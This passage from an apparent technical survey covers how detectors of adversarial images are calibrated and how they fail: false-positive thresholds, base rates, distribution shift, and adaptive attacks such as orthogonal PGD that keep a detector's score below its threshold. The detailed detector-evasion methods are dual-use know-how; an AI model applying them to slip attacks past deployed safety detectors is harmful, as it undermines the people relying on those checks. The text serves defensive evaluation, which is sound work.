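A common shortcut is to set the threshold at the mean of the clean scores plus two or three standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% lie above the two-deviation limit and 0.13% above the three-deviation limit. But many detector scores are distances, counts or sums of squares, which can't fall below zero but are sometimes very high. For an exponential distribution, which has this shape, 1.8% of scores exceed the three-deviation limit, about 14 times the bell-curve figure. For other distributions, the share can be as high as 10%.

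Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, set the threshold at two standard deviations for medical images. Their detector adds random noise to a scan and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. They justify this threshold by noting that about 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the mean, which implies 5% false positives if changes in both directions count. The measured rates ranged from 0.9% on brain scans to 5.9% on retinal photographs, both with the same classifier design.

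In *A Few Large Shifts*, clean images exceeded the detection limits more often than a bell curve predicts. The paper set limits at three standard deviations for the changes between successive layers, using clean images that had been cropped, flipped and altered with noise. On average, 3.57% of such images exceeded at least one limit. Under a bell curve, even ten limits would together flag at most 1.35%.

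*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) sets its threshold the way boxplots do, using the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. The goal is to flag no genuine images in the dataset. A few extreme scores affect this range less than they affect the standard deviation, but the share of genuine images flagged still depends on the shape of the score distribution. The usual boxplot limit, 1.5 interquartile ranges above the middle half, would flag 0.35% of genuine images if their scores followed a bell curve and 4.8% if they followed an exponential distribution.

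Other designers choose the threshold that best separates clean images from a known attack. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, adapted Otsu's method, a standard way to divide a greyscale picture into light and dark. Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximises

$$w_0w_1(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of scores on each side and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their averages. Their detector measures how closely an image's internal features resemble the average for any class, so a low value is suspicious. They used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 altered by AutoPGD, a version of PGD, at a budget of 8/255. The resulting threshold of 0.6855 caught 80.28% of the adversarial images. Sun and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate. They say that their method uses no prior information about attacks,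 but the threshold depends on this particular attack and budget.

Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a strong attack moves the mean to 4. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, Otsu's method puts the threshold at 2, which catches 97.7% of the attacks and rejects 2.3% of clean images. A weaker attack that moves the mean only to 2 then gets through half the time. If the designer had set the threshold using the weaker attack, it would be 1, and the detector would reject 15.9% of clean images. The quantile procedure would have given the same threshold in both cases because the clean images are the same.

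*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) chose the threshold with the best accuracy on a training set that included attacks. The detector wrongly rejected 1.73% of clean images on MNIST and 20.27% on CIFAR-10. *Feature Squeezing* instead allows a false-positive rate of at most 5%, arguing that most real inputs are harmless and that a detector with high accuracy can still raise too many false alarms.

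*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) suggests using the average score of adversarial images from any convenient attack, such as FGSM, as the threshold. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, the detector would miss about half of the images used to set it.

### ROC curves and AUC

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial images but also rejects more clean ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) reports AUC instead of accuracy because accuracy depends on the threshold, and users will want different thresholds. The paper also notes that AUC is less suitable when adversarial images are much rarer than clean ones.

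A detector can have a high AUC and still fail at the false positive rate an operator needs. Suppose 2% of clean images are night scenes that score higher than every adversarial image, and the other 98% score lower than every adversarial image. The AUC is 0.98. But if the operator can tolerate only 1% false positives, the threshold has to be set among the night scenes' scores, above every adversarial image, and the detector catches no attacks.

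Real detectors can show a milder version of this. *MEAD* (2022), which tests detectors against several attacks at once, reports an average AUC of 0.88 but a false-positive rate of 58.1% when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

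The paper therefore recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the detection rate for FGSM images was 95.4% at 10% false positives, 86.8% at 5% and 57.7% at 1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) suggests measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest false-positive rate an operator could handle.

### When attacks are rare

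Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches 95 of the adversarial images and rejects 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. In general, if a share $q$ of inputs are adversarial, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

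$$\frac{qD}{qD+(1-q)F}.$$

The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% throughout, which is generous, because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks.

| False-positive rate | Clean images rejected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detectors in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

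The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking customers to retake a photograph is a small inconvenience, but having staff inspect 50,000 pictures to find 95 attacks is a lot of work. The best threshold also depends on how often attacks occur, and *A Few Large Shifts* provides figures for working this out. At 1% false positives, the classifier and detector together handled 91.77% of clean images and 71.43% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 88.53% and 91.54% at 5%. An adversarial image counts as handled correctly if the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly.

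With these figures, the 5% threshold gives higher overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than about 14% of all inputs. That calculation treats a missed attack and a rejected customer as equally bad. If a missed attack were 100 times worse, the break-even share would be about 0.16%, still 16 times the share in the example.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes many clean images. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent clean images is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ equal to 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 images, so a designer who tests that many without a false alarm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one false alarm occurs, the same confidence requires about 47,000 images in total. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would still have only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 30,000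 images.

The images also have to be independent, so 30,000 frames from one video are not enough. AEPECKER's false-positive rate of 0.0% for JSMA on CIFAR-10 was measured on 1,000 clean images, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

Combining detectors raises the false alarm rate. If five independent detectors each reject 1% of clean images, and any one of them can reject an image, together they reject $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. To keep the total at 1%, each could reject only about 0.2% of clean images, and would catch fewer attacks. In practice, the same grainy photograph may trigger several detectors, which brings the total below 4.9%. *Feature Squeezing* avoids guessing this overlap by taking the highest score from its squeezers and setting one threshold on that, so its 5% limit on false alarms applies to the whole system.

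### How much ordinary images vary

The threshold must be above most clean scores, so it must be higher when those scores vary more. Much of the variation comes from texture. *Quality Adaptive Low-Rank Based JPEG Decoding with Applications* (2016) compressed several well-known test pictures at JPEG quality 25. The PSNR was 33.72 dB for a picture of a house and 28.90 dB for one of leaves, so the mean squared error was about three times larger for the leaves. Reconstruction distances like MagNet's vary between clean pictures for the same reason.

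Camera noise varies with the light and the sensor. Resizing also changes the scores, because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and enlarging it fills the gaps with intermediate values. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, which removes fine detail and can leave visible steps between blocks.

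These everyday changes can be as large as an attack. If an attack changes every value by its full budget $\epsilon$, the mean squared error is $\epsilon^2$, so

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-20\log_{10}\epsilon.$$

Doubling the budget lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. The following table compares full-budget attacks with published averages for ordinary processing. The JPEG figures come from *JDEC* (2024), except for quality 20, which comes from *Quantization Guided JPEG Artifact Correction* (2020). The social media figures come from *Encryption-then-Compression Systems using Grayscale-based Image Encryption for JPEG Images* (2018) and are based on 1,338 photographs uploaded to each site and downloaded again.

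| Change to the image | PSNR |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 43.1 dB |
| Every value changed by 2/255 | 42.1 dB |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 39.3 dB |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 36.9 dB |
| Every value changed by 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 34.2 dB |
| Upload to Twitter | 32.7 to 33.7 dB |
| Upload to Facebook | 30.2 to 32.5 dB |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 30.1 dB |

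Measured by PSNR, a full 4/255 attack changes a photograph less than saving it at quality 80, and an 8/255 attack changes it about as much as the most degraded Facebook upload. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different photographs and may have calculated PSNR on different colour channels. PGD also changes some values by less than the full budget, so its PSNR would be higher than the table shows.

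Two changes of equal size can still have different patterns, and a score that responds to the pattern may separate them. But whichever score the designer uses, the threshold has to be high enough to accept ordinary compressed and noisy pictures. An attacker can therefore raise the score of a clean image $x$ by as much as $\tau-s(x)$ without being detected. This margin is largest for pictures with low scores, and an attacker can often choose the picture. With Corbino's gradient-energy score, for example, a threshold high enough to accept the striped fabric would let an ordinary FGSM attack change the peppers by about 14 grey levels. No threshold is useful when clean and attacked scores overlap almost completely, as they did for the MRI scans.

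### When the images come from another source

The quantile guarantee no longer applies if the service starts receiving a different kind of picture. *A Few Large Shifts* set a threshold for 5% false positives on clean CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to harmlessly altered images. The last column gives the false-positive rate after setting a new threshold on images with the same alteration.

| Harmless change | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
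|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

A designer who tested only brightness and contrast would have thought the threshold was stable. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that its detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but it supports this only with results on Gaussian noise (96.43% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99). Those results don't rule out false alarms on pixelated or compressed images.

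*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) found that compression can cause far more trouble than noise. Its method is meant to recognise fake faces that have been altered to fool deepfake detectors. The method crops an image in three ways, records how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors change, and gives the 24 results to a random forest. In a pilot test, it had an AUC of 0.981 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unaltered fakes.

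They then ran the method on a competition's test set of 24,404 images whose processing history they didn't have. They estimated each image's JPEG quality from the visible block edges. The false-positive rate on real images was 6.7% at an estimated quality of 90 or above, 23.0% between 70 and 80, and 87.2% below 50. The overall rate comes to about 27% across the 6,002 images in their breakdown. In a smaller check on 20 real photographs, JPEG compression shifted the detectors' outputs in nearly the same way as an attack did, while strong noise and blur shifted them less similarly. Testing with strong noise alone could therefore have missed the false positives that compression causes.

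Kim and colleagues' next detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal features and those of known images, at five depths in a network. In a pilot, it perfectly separated 100 adversarial images from 100 clean and 100 JPEG-compressed ones. When they refitted the distances on the full collection, the average distance was 6.75 times larger than in the pilot, and the old decision rule detected none of their own 1,002 adversarial images. The cross-validated AUC was still 1.000. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold still fits their scale.

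Recalibrating on the new images can restore the false-positive rate, but it may let more attacks through. *A Few Large Shifts* tested this with a related score that compares each image with its clean original, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. A threshold set on cropped images caught 96.1% of attacks but rejected 22.3% of unattacked images with added noise and 26.6% of mirrored ones. Setting the threshold on a mixture of all three kinds brought the false-positive rate for each to between 4% and 6% but lowered the detection rate to 88.4%.

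An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of image and use lenient ones only where needed. An attacker could then submit an image of the kind with the most lenient threshold, provided the perturbation survived the processing. Kim and colleagues had already built their attack to survive JPEG compression at quality 80 by simulating the compression at every step.

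## Testing against an attacker who lowers the score

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can look for a perturbation that keeps the score below the threshold. The attack then has to meet three conditions:

$$\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\qquad C(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad s(x+\delta)\le\tau,$$

where $C$ gives the classifier's label and $y$ is the correct one. The detector adds only the third condition, and it is much like the second, because both concern a function of the pixels that the attacker can calculate for any candidate image. A published score is therefore one more constraint on the search. Its cost to the attacker depends on how closely the changes that fool the classifier match the changes that raise the score.

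### The cost in the linear case

Suppose the classifier and the score both respond linearly to a perturbation $\delta$, with gradients $w$ and $v$ respectively. The label changes once $w^\top\delta$ reaches some value $c$, and the score rises by $v^\top\delta$. Without a detector, the shortest successful perturbation points along $w$ and has length $d=c/\|w\|$. If the angle $\theta$ between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, this perturbation also raises the score.

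To leave the score unchanged, the attacker can use only directions at right angles to $v$. The best of these is what remains of $w$ after subtracting the part that points along $v$:

$$w_\perp=w-\frac{w^\top v}{v^\top v}\,v,\qquad \|w_\perp\|=\|w\|\sin\theta.$$

The shortest perturbation that changes the label and leaves the score alone is then

$$\|\delta\|=\frac{c}{\|w_\perp\|}=\frac{d}{\sin\theta}.$$

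| Angle between the gradients | Length of the perturbation, relative to no detector |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 45° | 1.41 |
| 30° | 2.00 |
| 10° | 5.76 |

At 60 degrees, the detector makes the attacker's perturbation only 15% longer. At zero degrees, the attacker has no solution, because any change that moves the classifier towards the wrong label also raises the score. Above 90 degrees, the direct perturbation already lowers the score, so the attacker doesn't need to adjust it.

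In practice the attacker can let the score rise up to the threshold. If this margin covers a share $\alpha$ of the rise that the direct perturbation would cause, the factor becomes $\sqrt{1+(1-\alpha)^2\cot^2\theta}$. At 60 degrees, a margin that covers half the rise reduces the extra length from 15% to 4%.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and holding one score fixed rules out only one of that many directions. Two unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.0026, so holding the score fixed would lengthen the perturbation by about 0.0003%. Holding $k$ unrelated scores fixed lengthens it by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-k/150{,}528}$. The factor is 1.002 for all 686 SPAM features and only 1.14 even for the 34,671 SRM features.

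Those figures assume that the scores are unrelated to the classifier, which favours the attacker. A designer would choose a score that attacks tend to raise, so the score's gradient may lie much closer to $w$. The factor also depends on the distance measure, and for an L-infinity budget it is $\|w\|_1/\min_\lambda\|w-\lambda v\|_1$ instead of $1/\sin\theta$.

### Where the linear picture fails

The angle can be very misleading for Corbino's gradient energy. If an FGSM pattern has little relation to the picture's own shading, its first-order effect on the score is close to zero and the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. The linear formula then predicts almost no penalty for the attacker, yet FGSM roughly quadrupled the score of the peppers image. The increase comes from the $\epsilon^2$ term, which the gradient at the clean image leaves out. To offset it, an attacker would have to smooth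 some of the picture's existing detail or choose a smoother perturbation.

The same thing happens wherever a score is near its minimum on clean images. The gradient there is close to zero, so a very small step in any direction barely changes the score, but a larger step in almost any direction raises it.

Other scores have no useful gradient. A pixel count stays constant until some value crosses a limit, then jumps. Rounding to a few colour levels behaves the same way. The attacker then has to use a smooth approximation of the score for a gradient search, or try many candidate images. This makes images that evade the detector harder to find, but they may be just as common.

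Even for smooth scores, both gradients change as the image changes, so the angle between them at the start may differ from the angle near the decision boundary. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) includes an attack called MADC that uses the projection above to raise a quality score while holding the mean squared error fixed. Because the projection is exact only for tiny steps, the attack has to adjust the image after each step to bring the error back to its fixed value.

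### Two aims in one search

PGD handles its budget easily, because it can move any image that leaves the budget back to the nearest allowed point. The set of images that pass a detector usually has a complicated shape, and there is no simple way to find its nearest point. Attackers have therefore tended to add the detector to the quantity they minimise:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L(x+\delta,t)+\lambda\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x)=s(x)-\tau.$$

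The loss $L$ is low when the classifier assigns the attacker's chosen wrong label $t$, and $g$ is negative when the detector accepts the image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two terms in the search.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why a good weight is hard to find. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector rejects it. If $\lambda$ is too large, the score falls far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. They call this second outcome, and the reverse, perturbation waste, because the attack has used part of its budget on a condition it had already met. The two gradients may also differ greatly in size, and their sizes change during the search, so a weight that works at the end may fail at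 the beginning. In the worst case, no fixed weight works throughout.

A badly chosen attack objective can make a weak detector look strong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked a detector that switches off random parts of the classifier and measures how much its predictions vary. With their first joint objective, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced this failure to the detector's term, whose size varied too much for any single weight to work. They then used an objective that pushed many randomised copies of the classifier towards the same wrong label, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

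Bryniarski and colleagues do without the weight. Their selective method works on the classifier while the label is not yet the target, and on the detector once it is. This can still go in circles, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and each step undoes the last. Their orthogonal method therefore removes the conflicting part. While the label still needs to change, it follows

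$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L^\top\nabla g}{\nabla g^\top\nabla g}\,\nabla g,$$

and once the label is right, $L$ and $g$ swap places. The expression is the same as $w_\perp$ in the linear case, except that the method recalculates it as the image changes. It therefore copes better with curved boundaries, though nothing guarantees that it will find an evading image when one exists.

### How much the attacker knows

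Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge doesn't know about the detector and uses a standard attack on the classifier. An attacker with partial knowledge knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how it was trained, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. An attacker with full knowledge has the classifier, the detector and all their parameters.

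An attacker with partial knowledge can train a copy of the detector, attack the copy, and hope that the result also fools the original. Carlini and Wagner measured how much distortion this requires by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. One detector they tested is a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial images. With full knowledge, evading it on MNIST took an average L2 distance of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected classifier. With partial knowledge, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a distance of 5.3, but an unprotected classifier with hidden parameters already required 5.1. Most of the extra distortion was needed because the attacker didn't have the classifier's parameters, and the detector added only 4%.

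The attacker needed less extra distortion when only the detector was hidden. For a detector that reads the classifier's internal layers, 84% of images that evaded the attacker's copy also evaded the defender's version, and 28% more distortion raised this to 98%. Against the randomised detector, 90% of the images transferred, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. Secrecy did not protect a detector that compares internal features with those of the training images. An attacker with 5% of the data could evade a detector built on the other 95% without any extra distortion.

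### Ten detectors from 2017

These measurements come from Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors that seven papers had proposed over the previous year. They ran their own L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always aiming for a chosen wrong label. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than claimed even against an attacker with no knowledge of the detector. An attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. The next table gives the average L2 distance for several of them.

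| Detector | Images | No detector | Evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity of internal features to training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under random changes to the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

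In the linear picture, an increase of about 10%, as in the first row, corresponds to an angle of 65 degrees. An increase from 2.05 to 3.81 corresponds to 33 degrees, and Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice changes of that size. The same detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than their originals. The randomised detector was the hardest to evade. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required about five times the usual distortion, but the changes were still invisible.

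The detectors that used pixel statistics were among the weakest. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial digits had unusually large amounts of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, but found that these patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always black in this dataset. The last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation. The difference between adversarial and normal images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

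An attacker can evade the score by leaving those patterns unchanged. To measure how much distortion this takes, Carlini and Wagner attacked classifiers that use only the first patterns. Fooling a simple network restricted to the first 25 patterns took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same network with all 784. But an unprotected convolutional network, the usual design for images, required more distortion than almost any of the restricted networks, and adding the restriction to a convolutional network made no difference.

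Blurring gave a similar result. A detector that averages each 3 by 3 block of pixels before classification undid 80% of the attacks not designed to get past it. Averaging is a linear step in front of the classifier, so Carlini and Wagner included it in the attack, and the mean distortion didn't increase. They conclude that methods that work on raw pixel values are too simple to detect strong attacks. The evidence for this is good on small images, but the study doesn't cover steganalysis, which needs larger ones.

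### MagNet and feature squeezing

MagNet's designers claimed only that it was secure against an attacker who lacks its parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* without using those parameters. They trained their own copies of MagNet's autoencoders and searched for images that fooled the classifier whichever copy processed them, while keeping every copied detector's score below a threshold stricter than the defender's. They then submitted the images to a separately trained MagNet.

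| Images | Protection | Success rate | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the distortion needed for a successful attack by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Part of that increase arose because the attacker didn't know MagNet's parameters and also had to get past the reformer, so the detector's contribution must be smaller. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.45 still corresponds to a PSNR of about 42 dB, roughly the same as changing every value by two grey levels. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune their attack's settings and expect that tuning them would lower the distortion.

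*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* found that attacks that keep the L1 distance small bypass MagNet even when the attacker doesn't know it is there, which agrees with Puccetti and colleagues' results for the elastic-net attack. By contrast, Meng and Chen found that MagNet blocked the standard Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST at every confidence level they tried. An attacker who tries several standard attacks may therefore bypass MagNet without adapting any of them.

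In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested feature squeezing against an attacker with full knowledge. They began with each squeezer by itself, looking for images that the classifier still got wrong after squeezing. They took 100 random test images from each dataset, removed those the classifier mislabelled, and found an evading image for each of the rest.

| Images | Squeezer | Average L2, no squeezing | Average L2, with squeezing |
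|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit colour | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 |

An attacker who knew about the median filter needed no extra distortion to bypass it, although the filter had repaired most standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Bypassing rounding took 2.8 times the distortion on MNIST and 4.4 times on CIFAR-10. Even with that increase, the CIFAR-10 images had a PSNR of about 35 dB, similar to ordinary JPEG compression.

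Rounding also has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues repeated the search from many random starting points and kept the images that were still misclassified after rounding. Repeated searches might have raised the success rate of Liang and colleagues' adaptive attack on a similar filter.

To evade the complete detector, the attacker also has to keep the predictions for the original and squeezed images close together. Warren He and colleagues did this too, and found the detector not much stronger than rounding alone. They then combined three detectors from unrelated papers, and evading all three took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one. The linear picture predicts this result when there are few scores and many directions in which to change the image.

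In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by making standard attacks stronger, with no adaptive objective and little visible distortion. A standard attack usually stops just past the decision boundary, where a little squeezing can restore the correct label. A stronger attack pushes the image further into the wrong class, which makes the wrong label more stable under squeezing and lowers the score without the attacker having to compute it.

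### Steganalysis features

Liu and colleagues had argued that attackers couldn't directly target a detector based on steganalysis because it isn't a neural network. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the version with SPAM features, which was one of their four target detectors and the only one they tested on ImageNet. SPAM rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts them, which gives no usable gradient. They replaced the counts with a smooth approximation, used its gradients to guide the search for adversarial images, and checked the images against the exact features.

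They set the detector's threshold at a fixed false-positive rate and measured success as the share of attacks in which the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. An attack that always fools the classifier but triggers the detector 6% of the time would score 94%. The table below shows results for an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. The first column of figures shows the attack success rates from the detectors' original papers.

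| Detector's evidence | Original papers | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 50% | Selective, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weak spots in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 50.5% |
| Activations inside the classifier | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 16.3% | 44.1% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% | 49.1% |
| SPAM features | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 54% | not run |

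At a false-positive rate of 50%, the detector accepts half of all clean images. At that threshold, the SPAM detector accepted at least 54% of the adversarial images, and its AUC was almost exactly 0.5, so it couldn't tell them from clean ones. The researchers found it hard to push an image's score below that of the clean original, which would be expected if clean photographs are already close to the minimum score. But the attacker only needs to match the clean image's score.

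Neither method was always better. Against the detector that reads internal activations, the selective method succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal method 37%, so a designer who had tried only the orthogonal method would have underestimated the attacker. At a budget of 0.031, close to the usual 8/255, and a 5% false positive rate, both methods succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on every detector they were tested against. The designers of two of the detectors checked the images and confirmed that they evaded detection.

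The SPAM result has some gaps because the detector Bryniarski and colleagues attacked differed from Liu and colleagues' original. They replaced the original's ensemble of linear classifiers with a small neural network, arguing that the ensemble isn't essential to the idea. Their description of SPAM also makes each difference depend on one previous difference instead of two, which gives 98 features rather than 686. They left out the larger SRM feature set because they considered its benefit marginal, but in Liu and colleagues' tests SRM did far better than SPAM against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

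The experiment therefore shows that a gradient attack can bypass a detector that counts pixel differences, but it doesn't measure how well the original system would resist such an attack. Bonnet and colleagues' results with GINA make it unlikely that SRM would do much better.

### Sparse changes and stored queries

An attacker can evade a detector that counts extreme pixels by limiting both the number of changes and the size of each one. AEPECKER, for example, never marks a value between 0.2 and 0.8.

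Treating the classifier as linear gives a rough estimate of how many more pixels the attacker must change. A pixel value of 0.5 can normally rise by 0.5, but by only 0.3 if it has to stay below 0.8. If all the altered pixels have the same influence on the classifier, the attacker needs about 1.7 times as many. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on Inception v3 would then need about 80 pixels on average instead of 48. The real number would be higher, because the attack has already used the most influential pixels.

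Esipov's detector would be harder to avoid in this way, because its limit depends on each pixel's neighbours and on the colours of the whole picture. But it rejects an image based on its most unusual pixel, so an attacker can still lower the score by spreading the change over more pixels. AEPECKER's Siamese network might detect smaller changes that the marking rule misses, so an attacker would need to include the network's score in the joint objective.

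Detectors that store past queries instead force the attacker to keep each query far enough from all earlier ones while still learning how the classifier responds to small changes. One way is to vary each query so that the detector's summary of the image changes but the label rarely does, such as with a small shift or a change in brightness. This variation makes the classifier's answers noisier. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, so if the variation triples the error, the attacker needs nine times as many queries for the same accuracy. One gradient on CIFAR-10 took 6,144 queries, so it would then take about 55,000.

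An operator who charges for queries or limits them may find this delay useful. Its value depends on the summary. A summary that ignores shifts and brightness would force the attacker to make larger changes, but it would also match more pictures from ordinary customers.

### Attacks on quality metrics

A detector that rejects poor-quality images gives the attacker a reason to raise the quality score. Some video encoders already have a setting that raises the score on a popular quality metric but can make the video look worse.

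Antsiferova and colleagues tested 15 no-reference metrics, all based on neural networks, against nine attacks designed to raise the score. They scaled each metric so that unattacked images scored between 0 and 1. Every metric was vulnerable, some much more than others. The average gain was 0.104 for MANIQA, the most stable by this measure, 0.170 for NIMA and 0.256 for CLIP-IQA. For FPR, it was 2.591, more than two and a half times the range of scores for unattacked images.

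Even MANIQA's gain exceeds the 0.071 gap between clean and altered photographs in Feng and Cai's test, although the metrics and scales differ. The ranking also depends on the attack. CLIP-IQA was the most robust against most of the iterative attacks, while MANIQA did better against attacks that add the same perturbation to every image. The more robust metrics often crop or resize the image first.

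The attacks in this benchmark only tried to lower the score, so the results don't show how much distortion an attacker would need to fool a classifier as well. They do show that the score is easy to lower. PSNR is more stable, because any changed pixel lowers it, but it requires the original image.

Attackers can also keep full-reference scores high. Clements and Lao, in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, steer an attack away from areas where changes would be obvious. On a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that avoids smooth areas raised the average SSIM from 0.885 with ordinary PGD to 0.980, and the PSNR from 32.3 to 37.2 dB. In a study with 86 people, the average rating improved from 3.87 to 2.90, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. They didn't test a detector, but one with a good estimate of the original would find less difference.

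Defenders have tried to protect the metrics by processing the image before scoring it. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 defences, using 14 attacks and seven metrics. The table below shows how far the attacks moved the score on average, as a percentage of the metric's range. The last column shows the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings under adaptive attack, where 1 is perfect agreement.

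| Processing before scoring | Shift, unaware attacker | Shift, adaptive attacker | Correlation, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 9.8% | 88.3% | 0.356 |
| Resizing | 14.1% | 81.1% | 0.241 |
| Differentiable JPEG compression | 11.9% | 32.4% | 0.651 |
| Partial regeneration by a diffusion model | 17.5% | 27.6% | 0.466 |
| Cropping | 16.0% | 22.2% | 0.441 |
| Rotation | 10.7% | 19.2% | 0.502 |

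Without any processing, the attacks moved the score by 60.3% and reduced the correlation from 0.748 to 0.453. Mirroring the picture appears to be one of the best defences when the attacker ignores it, but it offers no protection once the attacker includes it in the objective. Gushchin and colleagues attribute the better results of rotation, cropping and several other methods to randomness, which an attacker can't predict exactly. This matches the 2017 finding that a randomised detector was the hardest to bypass on CIFAR-10. However, the results vary widely between metrics and attacks, and the defences that best limited changes in the score weren't the ones that gave the best agreement with human ratings.

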